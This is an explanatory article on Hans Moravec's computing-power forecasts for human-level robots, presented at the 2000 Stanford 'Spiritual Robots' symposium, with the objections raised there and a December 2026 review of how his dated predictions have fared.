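# Hans Moravec at the 2000 Stanford symposium "Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?"

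## The symposium and what Moravec forecast there

Hans Moravec, born in 1948, is a roboticist who made his career at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. He is known for early work on robots that steer by sight and for forecasts about machine intelligence tied to the growth of computing power. He presented those forecasts on 1 April 2000 at a public symposium at Stanford University titled "Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?" He said the computers that robots could then carry were about as powerful as the brain of a small fish, and he expected robots to reach human-like reasoning in about thirty or forty years.

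The symposium's title conflates a prediction, whether machines will surpass people, with a value judgment, whether machines should then succeed people as the leading form of intelligent life. A person can consistently answer yes to the first question and no to the second. Moravec answered yes to both in print, but his prepared remarks at Stanford addressed only the first.

Moravec had been building robots since childhood, when his light-seeking mechanical turtle won first prize at a Montreal science fair. In the 1970s, as a doctoral student at Stanford, he helped design planetary rovers for NASA, according to Blair's *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*. He also programmed the Stanford Cart, a wheeled platform with a television camera, to find its way around obstacles. He then joined Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, where he became a principal research scientist. Raj Reddy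 founded the institute, as Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligentsia* records, though publicity for the symposium named Moravec as its founder. Moravec's first book, *Mind Children* (1988), plotted computing power over time and compared it with an estimate of the brain's. His second, *Robot: Mere Machine to Transcendent Mind*, followed in 1999.

### The event

The inventor Ray Kurzweil published *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in the same year that Moravec published *Robot*. The two men had independently reached much the same conclusion, that computers would overtake people within the coming century. Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist at Indiana University who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, organised the symposium to have the claim argued out in public. The computing pioneer Doug Engelbart passed the announcement on to a mailing list (Engelbart (2000), in *Hofstadter's Saturday,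 April 1st, Special*). The subject still seemed so odd that the organisers felt obliged to insist that the books were "not the works of crackpots", though they also called the books' scenarios "surrealistic, science-fiction-like, and often shocking".

Hofstadter had already run five symposia at Stanford in the autumn of 1997, shortly after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, on whether computers were approaching human-level creativity. He was highly sceptical at the time of claims that they were, according to the archive notes to Indiana University's *Human vs Computer Creativity*, but wanted to hear them from people who knew the programs. Most of the symposia drew about 200 people.

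The meeting in 2000 was bigger. Kurzweil and Moravec were two of the four main speakers. The others were Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, and John Holland, who invented genetic algorithms, a way of solving problems by breeding and selecting candidate solutions. Four more people made up the panel:

- Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist working on nanotechnology
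- Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired* magazine
- Frank Drake, the radio astronomer who headed the SETI Institute, which searches for extraterrestrial intelligence
- John Koza, who invented genetic programming, the breeding of whole computer programs

Hofstadter moderated. Entry was free, and the organisers set aside the last third of a four-and-a-half-hour afternoon for the audience.

Joy (2000) had just warned, in *Why the future doesn't need us* in that month's *Wired*, that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology were threatening to make humans an endangered species. Christine Peterson, who ran the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology group, circulated the symposium announcement with a note that things might "get a bit heated" and that many reporters would come. According to an attendee's report, The Integrity Papers' *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?*, 700 or 800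 people came and overflowed the hall.

Hofstadter opened by admitting that he had stacked the deck by inviting nobody who holds that intelligence requires a biological brain. He also did not want to spend the afternoon on whether a machine could be conscious. The Integrity Papers give his own version of the question as "Who will be 'we' in '93?", where '93 could be 2093 or 2493. The speakers disagreed sharply about how soon intelligent machines would arrive and whether to keep building towards them. Nobody on the platform was there to argue that such machines are impossible, so the absence of that objection is not evidence that anyone had answered it.

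A transcript of Moravec's talk at organism.earth is the best evidence for what he forecast. It covers only his talk and omits the audience's interruptions, so he sometimes answers a question the reader cannot see. TechNetCast, the webcasting arm of the programming magazine *Dr. Dobb's*, released recordings of the symposium in instalments. Hofstadter's introduction was available by 27 May, when Steven (2000), in *Stanford Spiritual Robots Webcast*, urged fellow subscribers to a mailing list to press for the rest. By late June, according to Tripathi (2000), in *spiritual robots replace us?*, five of the talks were available, the panel discussion was still to come, and Stanford's television channel was selling tapes. The notice on Foresight Institute's *Controversial "Spiritual Robots" Debate now Online* later listed all nine participants. But the recordings were files for RealPlayer, a media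 player of the time, and a surviving copy of one of the webcast pages shows error messages beside its video links. Indiana University's digital archive holds the 1997 symposia but not this one. The evidence for the panel discussion is therefore mostly what people in the audience wrote down afterwards.

Those gaps matter for Moravec's best-known phrase, "mind children", his name for intelligent machines seen as humanity's offspring and heirs, which does not occur in the transcribed talk. Kelly brought it up that afternoon. According to the transcript of Kelly (2000), in *Spiritual Robots*, he liked "Hans' formulation that robots are basically our mind children", although he went on to answer the symposium's question with "no way". Moravec had used the phrase twelve years earlier as the title of his first book.

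### MIPS and Moore's law

Moravec measured computers in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. An instruction is one elementary step, such as adding two numbers or fetching one from memory. He rated brains in the same unit, by how fast a computer would have to run to do the same job. A few months before the symposium, he had estimated in *Rise of the Robots* that robots would start to rival human intelligence at 100 million MIPS, or 100 trillion instructions per second.

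The other idea behind the talk is Moore's law. In the mid-1960s Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of the chip maker Intel, noticed that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling at regular intervals, and he revised the interval in the 1970s. A speaker recalled in Partisan Review (2000) that for a long time only a small group of computer scientists paid attention. By the time of the symposium, people used the name loosely for the exponential growth of computing power per dollar.

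Moravec needed the loose version. A robot that replaces one low-paid worker cannot carry a computer that costs more than the worker does, so he cared about how much computing power a cheap onboard machine could deliver. In an abstract from that autumn, Moravec (2000, *Robots*) wrote that this onboard power had grown a hundredfold over the 1990s, which means it doubled about every eighteen months. Another decade at the same pace would turn 1,000 MIPS into 100,000.

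### The talk

Moravec spoke after Joy and spent much of his time replying to him, then hurried through the subject he had come to discuss. He called robotics "the underdog", saying that biotechnology was about to have a large impact and nanotechnology was already useful in small ways, while robots had disappointed everyone. He let Kurzweil's talk stand for his own on the general prospects for machine intelligence, but they disagreed about how to achieve it. Kurzweil hoped to reverse-engineer the brain and simulate its neurons, or even to copy whole minds into computers (uploading, which Moravec called a "full download"). Moravec expected intelligence to grow out of a commercial industry that sold robots for dull physical work.

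No such industry existed, and he began by explaining why. People had dreamed of mechanical servants since at least the 1920s. Computers had taken over much of the world's paperwork, but the cleaning, carrying and small repairs remained. These chores look easy, and employers pay little for them, yet the electrical robots of the 1920s could do almost nothing. By the 1960s, factory vehicles carried goods by following signals from wires under the floor, which required only a couple of vacuum tubes. Robots gained microprocessors in the 1980s. The vehicles of that decade steered by markers on the walls or by programs written for a single route, and a specialist had to install each vehicle.

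Moravec said the market had failed because the robots needed that specialist. In his example, a robot floor cleaner, somebody had to map every room and come back whenever the owner wanted a new area cleaned. Paying a person the minimum wage to push an ordinary machine was much cheaper. Robots that patrolled warehouses at night had the same problem, and only a couple of hundred were in use. The industry lacked a robot that could be put down in an unfamiliar place and work out where it was.

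Researchers, including Moravec, had been attempting this for decades. In 1979 the Stanford Cart crossed a cluttered room on its own, keeping a map of about thirty objects. It took about five hours to cover thirty metres, which Moravec told the audience "was the state of the art."

Two decades later he had 1,000 MIPS to work with, and a couple of hundred megabytes of memory. A robot with that much computing could compare the images from pairs of cameras, as a person judges depth with two eyes, and build a three-dimensional map of its surroundings with hundreds of thousands or even millions of points. It could do so about once a second. He called this the bare minimum for the job, and said it had been out of reach throughout the 1980s and for most of the 1990s. (The attendee's report in The Integrity Papers has the figures differently: machines stood at 10 MIPS and needed 1,000 or more to match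 living things. In the transcript the 1,000 MIPS are already in hand, and they buy the equivalent of a guppy.)

Moravec based his case for a coming market on the reliability he expected from three-dimensional maps. Research robots were already finding their way along corridors with two-dimensional maps, but they got lost or stuck about once a day, which no factory would accept. With three-dimensional maps, he said, the time between failures should increase to months, which would probably be enough for a first range of products. The daily failures had been observed in working robots, but the figure of months was an estimate for a system he was still developing, and all the product dates that followed depended on it.

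He expected three-dimensional mapping to appear on industrial vehicles within five years, by about 2005. An ordinary factory worker would lead the vehicle along a new route once. The vehicle would store the shape of its surroundings and use it to locate itself afterwards, so the factory would not need to employ a specialist. Sales would then rise from almost nothing to hundreds of thousands of machines, perhaps a few million. If anything, Moravec grew more confident over the following months. In the October abstract, he expected a likely first product, about the size of a basketball, within three years.

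Moravec expected success in factories to give the technology enough credibility for the home. He planned to have a robot vacuum cleaner ready before 2010. The buyer would take it out of its box and switch it on, and it would explore the house and make a map. The owner could then ignore it 99% of the time. It would choose times to clean when nobody was home, slide under the furniture, and return to a docking station to recharge and empty its dust. A person would clear the dustbin about once a month. Moravec showed a drawing of the machine, with small cameras set into its body like buttons, and admitted that it was "just a fantasy design".

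A mass market for vacuum cleaners would pay for larger household machines with arms. These would fetch things and put them away, scrub level surfaces, and later clean windows and toilets. Eventually one would have so many uses that its maker would stop building it for any particular one. Moravec called this the universal robot, a mobile robot with arms that can be programmed for almost any simple chore. Its owner would load a program for each task, as on a personal computer. In his sketch, the arms and sensor head rode up and down a central shaft that also supplied them with power and data, and the robot could use one arm to attach another. He thought the first generation might arrive as soon as 2010, though he put it more loosely than that, in the middle of a longer thought about evolution.

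The later dates are less secure because each product was supposed to pay for the next, so a delay in the factories would push back everything after it. Moravec also wanted a series of increasingly capable household robots between the vacuum cleaner, which he dated to before 2010, and the universal robot, which he dated to perhaps 2010 itself. Unless the vacuum cleaner came early in the decade, that left hardly any time for the machines in between.

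Moravec described the universal robot as only the start of "a long evolution" through four generations of machines, which he compared with stages in the evolution of animals. The last generation would be able to reason. He said this evolution would take "several decades at least", then "thirty, forty years even", and noted that the other speakers had been talking about much the same span. He did not say when this period would begin. It would end between 2030 and 2040 if counted from the talk, or between 2040 and 2050 if counted from the first universal robot, which he had just been describing. The later range fits better with *Rise of the Robots*, where he expected machines to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050.

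## Why Moravec expected human-level robots by about 2040, and who doubted it

Moravec estimated the human brain's computing speed in MIPS (millions of instructions per second) and then estimated when a cheap computer would match it. In *Rise of the Robots*, he concluded that a freely moving robot with human intellectual abilities would exist by 2040.

Moravec first had to explain why human-level robots were so far off when computers already beat people at arithmetic. The computers of the 1950s did the work of thousands of clerks, yet when researchers connected them to robot arms, they took hours to find and grasp a few wooden blocks. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, Moravec (2000) attributed this to evolution. Animals survived for hundreds of millions of years by seeing and moving well, and they did not need arithmetic. Comparing computers with people at arithmetic therefore greatly overstates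 the computers' power. A fair comparison needed a task that brains do well and that programmers had also managed to automate.

### From the retina to the brain

The retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye, processes the image before any signal leaves the eye. A layer a tenth of a millimetre thick detects edges and motion in about a million small regions, and makes about ten detections a second in each. Moravec had written programs that did the same with camera images, and he knew that even an efficient one needed at least 100 instructions per detection. He could therefore rate the retina as a computer:

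10 million detections per second × 100 instructions = 1 billion instructions per second = 1,000 MIPS

He then scaled up by weight. The circuitry in that layer weighs about 0.02 grams and a human brain about 1,500 grams, or 75,000 times as much:

1,000 MIPS × 75,000 = 75 million MIPS

He rounded this to 100 million MIPS and judged that a typical 1999 personal computer was at least a million times too slow.

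A millionfold increase takes about twenty doublings. The gap would close in 20 years if computing power doubled every year, in 30 if it doubled every eighteen months, and in 40 if it doubled every two years. Moravec had seen all three rates: two years before 1980, eighteen months in the 1980s and one year in the 1990s. He wrote that "at the present pace" closing the gap would take 30 or 40 years, although at the one-year rate he had just reported it would take only 20. By December 2000 he was estimating two or three decades.

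Moravec's date depends only weakly on his estimate of the brain's computing power. If the brain needs ten times more computing than he thought, that adds a little over three doublings, or three to seven years. The error could well be larger. Bradbury (2000), in *RE: Hofstadter Symposium*, a mailing-list post from the week after the event, mentioned estimates for the optic pathway of 1 to 100 billion operations a second, and Moravec's figure for the retina is at the bottom of that range. But even a hundredfold error adds only seven to thirteen years. The doubling time matters more, and these delays assume that computing power keeps doubling. If computers stopped improving at the speed Moravec thought sufficient, and the brain needed ten times more, his prediction would fail.

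In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) recalled that engineers had predicted in the mid-1970s, when the smallest details on a chip measured 3 micrometres, that chip progress would end, and had predicted it again in 1996. The first prediction had proved badly wrong. He expected existing methods to last another decade and new kinds of component to take over after that.

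The step from the retina to the whole brain is much weaker than the rest of Moravec's calculation, and he called it "a risky extrapolation". It assumes that a gram of brain does about as much computing as a gram of retina, and that programmers will find equally efficient shortcuts for the whole brain. His total is about 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron. He conceded that this was probably too little to simulate a real neuron, which can send 1,000 finely timed pulses a second. The figure applies to programs that reproduce what about a thousand neurons do together, without simulating each one.

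Moravec told the Stanford audience that Kurzweil's neuron-level approach gives a larger estimate of the computing power needed. He said he preferred to replace a few hundred neurons with the most efficient code for the same job. This requires less computing, but a programmer can write the code only if they already know what those neurons compute. People knew this for edge detection but not for most of the brain.

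Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, and an ordinary computer needed about 16,000 instructions to examine one. Deep Blue was therefore equivalent to an ordinary computer running at about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, and he took the close match between Kasparov and Deep Blue as support for the estimate. But he had no separate measurement of Kasparov's efficiency, and one third would have sounded about as plausible if Deep Blue had needed to be ten times faster to win.

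Moravec's other large assumption was that robots would become skilled once computers were powerful enough. He supported this with examples from thirty years of machine vision. At 1 MIPS a program could track a white line, at 100 MIPS it could follow a road, and at 1,000 MIPS it could coarsely map a room in three dimensions. More power also changed how people wrote programs. Around 10 MIPS, programs that read printed text relied on hand-coded rules for parts of letters, but past 100 MIPS they could learn unusual typefaces from examples.

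He used the same argument to explain why half a century of research had produced only insect-like machines. General computing power grew a hundred thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, but AI funding shrank and researchers used the gains to buy cheaper computers, so an individual AI program still ran at about 1 MIPS. On this view, the real test of AI had barely begun by 1990. Moravec's record shows machines gaining skills as computing power rose, but it stops at about 10,000 MIPS, and he extrapolated from there to 100 million.

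### Four generations of robots

Moravec expected robots to be useful long before they had human brainpower. He described four generations of universal robots, each with its own computing power and way of working.

The first of these robots would have 5,000 MIPS, comparable to a lizard. It could not handle anything its programmers had not foreseen, and Moravec expected it to work inefficiently, or fail, whenever circumstances changed. He thought it would sell anyway because there was enough dull work in the world for it to do.

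At 100,000 MIPS, comparable to a mouse, a robot could learn from its own results. Each step in a program would have alternatives, such as gripping a handle from above or from below. Software that Moravec called "conditioning modules" would issue a positive signal when the robot finished quickly or kept its batteries charged, and a negative one when it broke something. The robot would gradually favour the alternatives that had led to positive signals. This is a form of reinforcement learning, which is slow and would require the robot to break things before it learned to avoid doing so.

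The third generation, with a monkey's 5 million MIPS, would make most of its mistakes in simulation. Each robot would have a model of its surroundings, including the weight and texture of objects, their names and proper places, and the goals and feelings of the people and robots nearby. It would rehearse a task in the model first, and correct the model when events turned out differently. Moravec thought this would give the robot "a kind of consciousness". If someone asked why there were candles on the table, it could use the model to answer that its owner liked candlelit dinners and that it liked to please its owner. He expected that building the simulators would take thousands of programmers.

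The fourth generation, at 100 million MIPS, would add abstract reasoning. Programs could already reason as well as people in narrow fields, but they depended on people to connect their symbols to the world. A medical diagnosis program, for example, needed a doctor to enter the symptoms and carry out the treatment. In a fourth-generation robot, the simulator would make that connection. The robot could form an abstract plan, try it in simulation, and reject it if it failed. Moravec compared this to a 1959 program by Herbert Gelernter that checked geometric statements against diagrams before trying to prove them.

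Moravec's fourth generation of robots would need 100 million MIPS, 20,000 times the first generation's 5,000, which is a little over fourteen doublings. If the first generation arrived in 2010 and power doubled every two years, the fourth would follow in about 2039, so the forecast of 2040 does not depend on the yearly doubling of the 1990s continuing. The first generation needed only five times the 1,000 MIPS that Moravec already had, so most of the ten years he allowed before its arrival in 2010 was time for an industry to grow.

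Moravec also compared the history of robots with the history of animals. In about 1950 the psychologist William Grey Walter built "tortoises" that steered towards light using two vacuum-tube amplifiers, and Moravec likened them to bacteria. In the early 1960s the Hopkins Beast wandered the corridors of a laboratory and plugged itself into wall sockets. Moravec likened it to a single-celled hunter such as *Paramecium*. He compared the first computer-controlled robots, around 1970, to the Cambrian explosion of 550 million years ago, when animals with nervous systems multiplied, and the Stanford Cart of 1980 to a slug.

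Moravec compared the growth of the largest nervous systems, measured in neurons, with the growth of large computers' memory, measured in bits. Early fish had perhaps 100,000 neurons 470 million years ago, and computers had 100,000 bits by 1955. Amphibians reached a few million neurons 370 million years ago, and computers reached millions of bits by 1965. Engineering had achieved about as much growth in a decade as evolution had in a hundred million years, which made it ten million times as fast. In the slides for his October 2000 abstract, Moravec gave the same ratio in doubling times. The largest nervous systems doubled in size every fifteen million years, and robot controllers doubled in processing power every year or two.

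The parallel gives a rate of growth but no date for human-level robots. Moravec acknowledged that matching one bit to one neuron was arbitrary. By that measure, ordinary computers would have matched the human brain's 100 billion neurons by about 2005, 35 years before he expected human intelligence. He also drew a bolder conclusion from the parallel, that his route "demands no great theories or insights". Evolution had produced intelligence in small steps without any understanding of how it worked, and he thought engineers could do the same.

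### How his dates moved

Moravec had been making such forecasts since the 1970s. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, set out how they had changed.

| When he made the forecast | Operations per second to match a brain | Machine he had in mind | When it could be ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1 trillion | A million linked microprocessors, paid for by a project like the Apollo programme | In about 10 years |
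| End of the 1970s | 1 trillion | A supercomputer, with the effort that weapons laboratories put into theirs | In about 20 years |
| Mid-1980s | 10 trillion | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| Late 1990s | 100 trillion | A $1,000 personal computer | About 2030 |

Moravec's estimate of the computing power needed to match the human brain rose a hundredfold as he changed his method. He first counted switching operations in the brain. In the 1980s he based the estimate on the retina and scaled up by number of neurons. In the 1990s he scaled up by volume instead, because neurons elsewhere in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and that change alone raised the estimate tenfold.

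The forecast date moved by more than forty years, mostly because nobody spent the billions of dollars that the early forecasts had assumed. The later forecasts depended only on ordinary computers getting cheaper. Scientific American reported that Raj Reddy, the founder of Moravec's institute, still doubted that society would invest billions to create robots that exceed human abilities. Moravec's plan no longer required that investment, provided that each generation of robots sold.

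His forecasts for the robots themselves slipped too. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) expected a thousandfold increase in computing power over the next decade to make reptile-like machines possible. The increase came roughly on time, but by 2000 he compared the resulting machines to a guppy, and the lizard-like ones had not yet arrived.

In 2000 alone, Moravec gave several dates for the first universal robot. His April date was perhaps as soon as 2010. The October abstract has "sometime after 2010", and the accompanying slides list it under 2020. In December he wrote "perhaps by 2010", but he may have reused that sentence, which is almost identical to one in *Rise of the Robots*. The final date depends on which starting date is used. Fourteen two-year doublings from 2020 lead to about 2049, which agrees with the abstract's forecast that machines could do every human task by mid-century.

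### The objections

The oldest objection came from Moravec's doctoral adviser, John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI. Moravec (1976), in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, had argued that AI was short of computing power. McCarthy replied in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976) that the computers of the day could reach human-level intelligence if programmed well enough. He also saw no guarantee that the ideas of the time would produce it even on machines a billion times more powerful, a thousand times beyond what Moravec was asking for.

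In *Ripples and Puddles*, Moravec granted that existing hardware might be enough for reasoning, but called the idea "preposterous for sensing", because eyes and ears take in megabytes of raw data every second. This is a good argument for faster hardware, but a computer fast enough to process the data still needs a program that makes sense of it. John Holland stressed the same problem at Stanford.

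In *Re: Hofstadter Symposium*, a mailing-list report, Linksvayer (2000) described a debate about speed, with Holland and Koza on the slow side against Kurzweil and Moravec. Holland, a professor of computer science and psychology at the University of Michigan, pointed out that Moore's law describes hardware and that software had not kept up. Kurzweil had claimed that something like Moore's law applied to software too, but when Holland asked him about it, Kurzweil mentioned only better programming tools.

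Holland also distrusted long forecasts without strong theory behind them. He pointed to fusion power, which was still far off after five decades of work and billions of dollars because, he believed, the theory was not good enough. He thought people understood very little about intelligence. In an essay for the collection *The Next Fifty Years*, he wrote that prediction is "fraught with hazard" when it involves complex adaptive systems, whose many parts keep adjusting to one another.

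He used the board game Go, which is easier than most of life, to show how complexity can offset gains in speed. A program that plays by searching ahead must consider every reply to every move. A chess player typically has about 35 legal moves, and a Go player has around 250 for much of the game. Counting each side's turn separately, a computer made a thousand times faster by ten doublings of speed can look about two moves further ahead in chess, but barely more than one in Go.

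Chess, Moravec's favourite game, supported the opposite conclusion. Chess programs had gone from hopeless to world champion in forty years, which he credited to a handful of good ideas and, above all, to a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences the machines could explore. The disagreement is about whether the remaining human skills resemble chess, where speed accounted for most of the improvement, or Go as it stood in 2000, where speed alone was producing no real progress. (Programs did later beat the best Go players.) Moravec's list of successes in vision gave him some reason to expect that the remaining skills would resemble chess, but it was not evidence about skills that nobody had yet managed to program.

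An audience member brought up a robot that walked using only twelve transistors, although researchers had found it extremely hard to make robots walk with digital computers that ran at many MIPS. Moravec seemed to reply that tiny digital computers would end up cheaper anyway. That may be true, but it doesn't address the difficulty of finding the right method. The robot's builder had found it, and a MIPS rating is a poor guide to how hard that is.

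Moravec's best answer to Holland was that evolution had worked without a theory. Koza, whose work was evolving computer programs, told the symposium that evolving a program to imitate roughly one second of brain activity took about 10¹⁵ operations (a million billion), though Linksvayer admitted that he was hazy about the details.

Koza's published work gives a firmer figure for a related amount of computation. Bennett, Koza and colleagues, in *Building a Parallel Computer System for $18,000 that Performs a Half Peta-Flop*, tallied 23 runs of genetic programming that had produced results as good as human work, such as electronic filters, amplifiers and a robot controller. An average run took three and a half days on a 64-processor machine and used about 1.5 × 10¹⁵ processor cycles. These were problems in engineering, mathematics and biology, so "one second of brain activity" can only be a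 loose equivalence.

Koza's figure of 10¹⁵ operations is the amount of computing needed to find a program. If it were the amount needed to run a mind for one second, it would be ten times Moravec's 10¹⁴ and would delay human-level robots by only three to seven years. An average run in the published list made about 33 million tests of candidate programs, at about 45 million cycles a test. Running the winning program once takes no more computing than one test, so the search took tens of millions of times as much computing as a single run of the program it found.

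Kurzweil replied that a machine has to learn a skill only once. His company's speech-recognition software had taken a long time to train, but every customer received a trained copy. Bradbury made the same point on the mailing list, writing that training makes a brain expensive but copies of a trained one would be very cheap. Moravec had already proposed in 1998 that large computers at the factory, perhaps a thousand times more powerful than a robot's own computer, should do the learning and pass the results on to every robot.

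Once the first robot exists, it can be copied, but somebody still has to develop it. Koza's figure covers one small piece of a mind, and nobody at the symposium could say how many pieces there are. The pieces must also work together. Billy Brown, another subscriber to the list, thought researchers might evolve small components but that combining them would be a big problem. Bradbury agreed that the interesting part would be whatever weighs the components' results and chooses between them.

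Koza did not regard this obstacle as permanent. In *Human-competitive results produced by genetic programming* (2010), he counted at least 76 such results and observed that their number and complexity had grown roughly in step with available computing power. His objection is therefore a reason to expect a delay of unknown length, whereas Holland's is a reason to doubt that anyone could predict the date.

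### The test Moravec set himself

In *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec described what would count against his view. If more computing power does lead to human mental abilities, robots should match the abilities of one animal after another as their computers reach the power of each animal's brain, and finally match people. If it does not, researchers will find "specific animal or human skills that elude implementation in robots" even though the robots have enough power to match the whole brain. They would then have to identify the principle that brains use and computers lack. He saw no evidence yet that there was one.

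This test can start before hardware reaches human level, since a robot with 5,000 MIPS that cannot do what a lizard does would already count against his argument. But Moravec set no limit on how long programmers may take once the computing power is available, so his defenders can always blame a missing skill on unfinished software. The power required also depends on his estimate for the brain, which he had already raised a hundredfold and could raise again. For a stricter test, one could hold him to 100 million MIPS and, some years after affordable computers pass that mark, list what people and animals can do that robots still cannot.

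## How the forecasts stood in December 2026

By December 2026, computing power was on or ahead of Moravec's schedule, but robots were well behind it. The table lists his dated forecasts chronologically.

| Forecast | Date he gave | What happened | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A "navigation head" to fit on industrial machines | By 2003 | His company was building its vehicles in 2004 | Missed |
| A large market for industrial vehicles that map their own routes | About 2005 | Yearly sales of transport robots passed 100,000 in the 2020s | Late |
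| Small robot vacuum cleaners | About 2005 | The Roomba went on sale in 2002 | Met |
| A vacuum cleaner that maps a home and empties itself | Before 2010 | iRobot sold one from 2018 | Late |
| 10 trillion operations a second for $10 million | Before 2010 | A university did it for about $6 million by 2004 | Met |
| Universal robots | 2010, or by 2020 | Nobody sells one | Missed |
| 100 trillion operations a second for $1,000 | About 2030 | Graphics cards had roughly reached it by 2025, after inflation | Met, if arithmetic operations count |
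| Robots as competent as larger mammals | 2030 | None yet | Open |
| Human-level robots | 2040 to 2050 | None yet | Open |

### Robots in factories and homes

Moravec co-founded Seegrid in Pittsburgh in 2003 to sell vehicles that steer by three-dimensional maps. In April 2004 he wrote that the company was building them with onboard computers that could do about a billion operations a second. The vehicles work much as he had told the Stanford audience they would, with a worker leading the truck along each new route once. *You, Robot* (Walter, 2005), a profile, presented the firm as the start of a journey "from warehouse drones to robo sapiens". Seegrid survived bankruptcy proceedings in 2014, but twenty years after the profile it was still making warehouse vehicles.

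The market Moravec expected appeared about fifteen years late. The International Federation of Robotics, a trade body, counted more than 100,000 transport and logistics robots sold to businesses in 2024, and Amazon announced its millionth warehouse robot in 2025. But most of Amazon's machines navigate by reading markers on the floor, which is close to the 1980s method that Moravec wanted to replace. His own approach has therefore spread less widely than the robots themselves.

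Better evidence for that approach comes from Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and Robust AI, which makes warehouse carts. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026), Brooks reported that Robust AI has mobile robots working all over North America, none of them operated remotely. Anyone on the warehouse floor can redirect a cart by taking hold of its handlebar. The carts are the kind of machine Moravec wanted, one that needs no visiting specialist.

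The first successful home robot, iRobot's Roomba, launched in 2002 without the mapping technology that Moravec considered essential. It covered most of a floor by wandering and turning whenever it bumped into furniture. Models that mapped the home followed around 2010, and in 2018 iRobot combined mapping with a dock that emptied the robot's dustbin. Brooks puts the number of iRobot's cleaning robots in homes at 55 million.

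In April 2026, after years of refusing interviews, Moravec agreed to one with New York magazine. According to a Chinese account of the interview, Huxiu's *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026), he said that his latest vacuum cleaner, made by the Chinese company Roborock, was the first to live up to his hopes from the 1980s.

Moravec also expected sales of robot vacuum cleaners to pay for their successors, but they did not. iRobot sold tens of millions of machines but never released a household robot with arms, and it filed for bankruptcy in December 2025. The closest product to Moravec's next step is a 2025 Roborock vacuum cleaner with a small folding arm that can pick up a sock.

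The remaining forecast is the universal robot. Brooks wrote in mid-2026 that no laboratory had yet demonstrated a robot that could get around almost any American home, with its steps, clutter and narrow gaps. He said the "homes" in company videos are like film sets, with wide clear walkways and no people. He also had not seen a solid demonstration of a robot helping an old person get out of bed, wash or use the toilet. Even the food-delivery robots on city pavements need at least three people per delivery. One loads the food, one takes it out, and one stands by to steer remotely when something goes wrong.

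Humanoid robots have done some paid work. For most of 2025, one from the American company Figure loaded sheet-metal parts for welding at a BMW plant. But this was a single task in a fixed place, like the work industrial robots have always done. When the company 1X began taking orders for a $20,000 household humanoid in October 2025, it told buyers that its staff could steer the robot remotely through chores it had not learned.

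The larger numbers are still plans. Hyundai intends to put Boston Dynamics' Atlas humanoids into its factory in Georgia from 2028, first for repetitive and dangerous jobs and by 2030 for more complex assembly (Shimabukuro, 2026). Tesla has converted car assembly lines in California to make its Optimus humanoid, and Shah (2026) reports in *They're coming for our bodies* that Elon Musk hopes to build a million a year. A factory can produce a million robots before anyone knows how to make one clean a kitchen reliably, so these plans are better evidence of investors' confidence than of what the robots can do.

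### How far off is dexterity?

In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026*, Brooks (2026) forecast that over the decade to 2036 the dexterity of robots in real use "will remain pathetic compared to human hands". He also expects walking humanoids to stay too dangerous for people to stand near unless engineers invent new kinds of mechanism. In a September 2025 essay, he attributed his pessimism about hands to the training data. Companies were training humanoids mostly on video of people doing chores, but a human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors, and video does not record what they detect. Speech and image recognition had succeeded with data that captured the right signal, but nobody had collected such data for touch on anything like the same scale.

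The case for optimism is that neural networks avoid the problem that defeated earlier attempts. No programmer can write code for every odd home in which a robot might have to find the laundry, sort it and clean the lint trap, as The New York Times noted in a profile of Brooks. A neural network (a program whose behaviour comes from adjusting millions of numerical connections to fit examples) does not need that code. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed a wheeled robot with two arms tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. If such robots improve with more data as language models did, they could gain the missing skills quickly and at about the same time.

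Much depends on reliability, and on whether a robot can learn fine handling from sight and recordings of human-operated arms or needs touch as well. Moravec said in 2000 that factories would reject a machine that got stuck once a day, and a robot that tidies an unfamiliar kitchen most of the time falls well short of that standard. Both camps have money at stake, since Brooks sells wheeled carts and his opponents sell humanoids. But Brooks has the better record on home robots, and so far the optimists have shown demonstrations, not the products he asks for.

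In his slides, Moravec predicted robots comparable to larger mammals in 2030. Brooks expects no AI system with the continuing existence of a mouse before 2030, and no robot as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048. If Brooks is right about the dog, robots will not reach human level by 2040 and are very unlikely to do so by 2050.

### A brain's worth of computing for $1,000

Moravec estimated the human brain's computing power at 100 trillion operations a second and expected that much computing power to cost $1,000 by about 2030. Graphics cards are the cheapest way to buy computing on that scale. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5090 went on sale in January 2025 at a list price of $1,999 and can perform about 105 trillion calculations a second at standard precision. The RTX 5080, at $999, can perform about 56 trillion.

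Whether that meets the forecast depends partly on inflation. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern (2026), in *30 Questions for Hans Moravec*, converts $1,000 of 1998 money to about $2,200 in 2026. With that adjustment, the larger card reached the target five years early, although it also needs a computer to run in and has often sold for more than its list price. Without the adjustment, the smaller card was one doubling short of the target with five years left.

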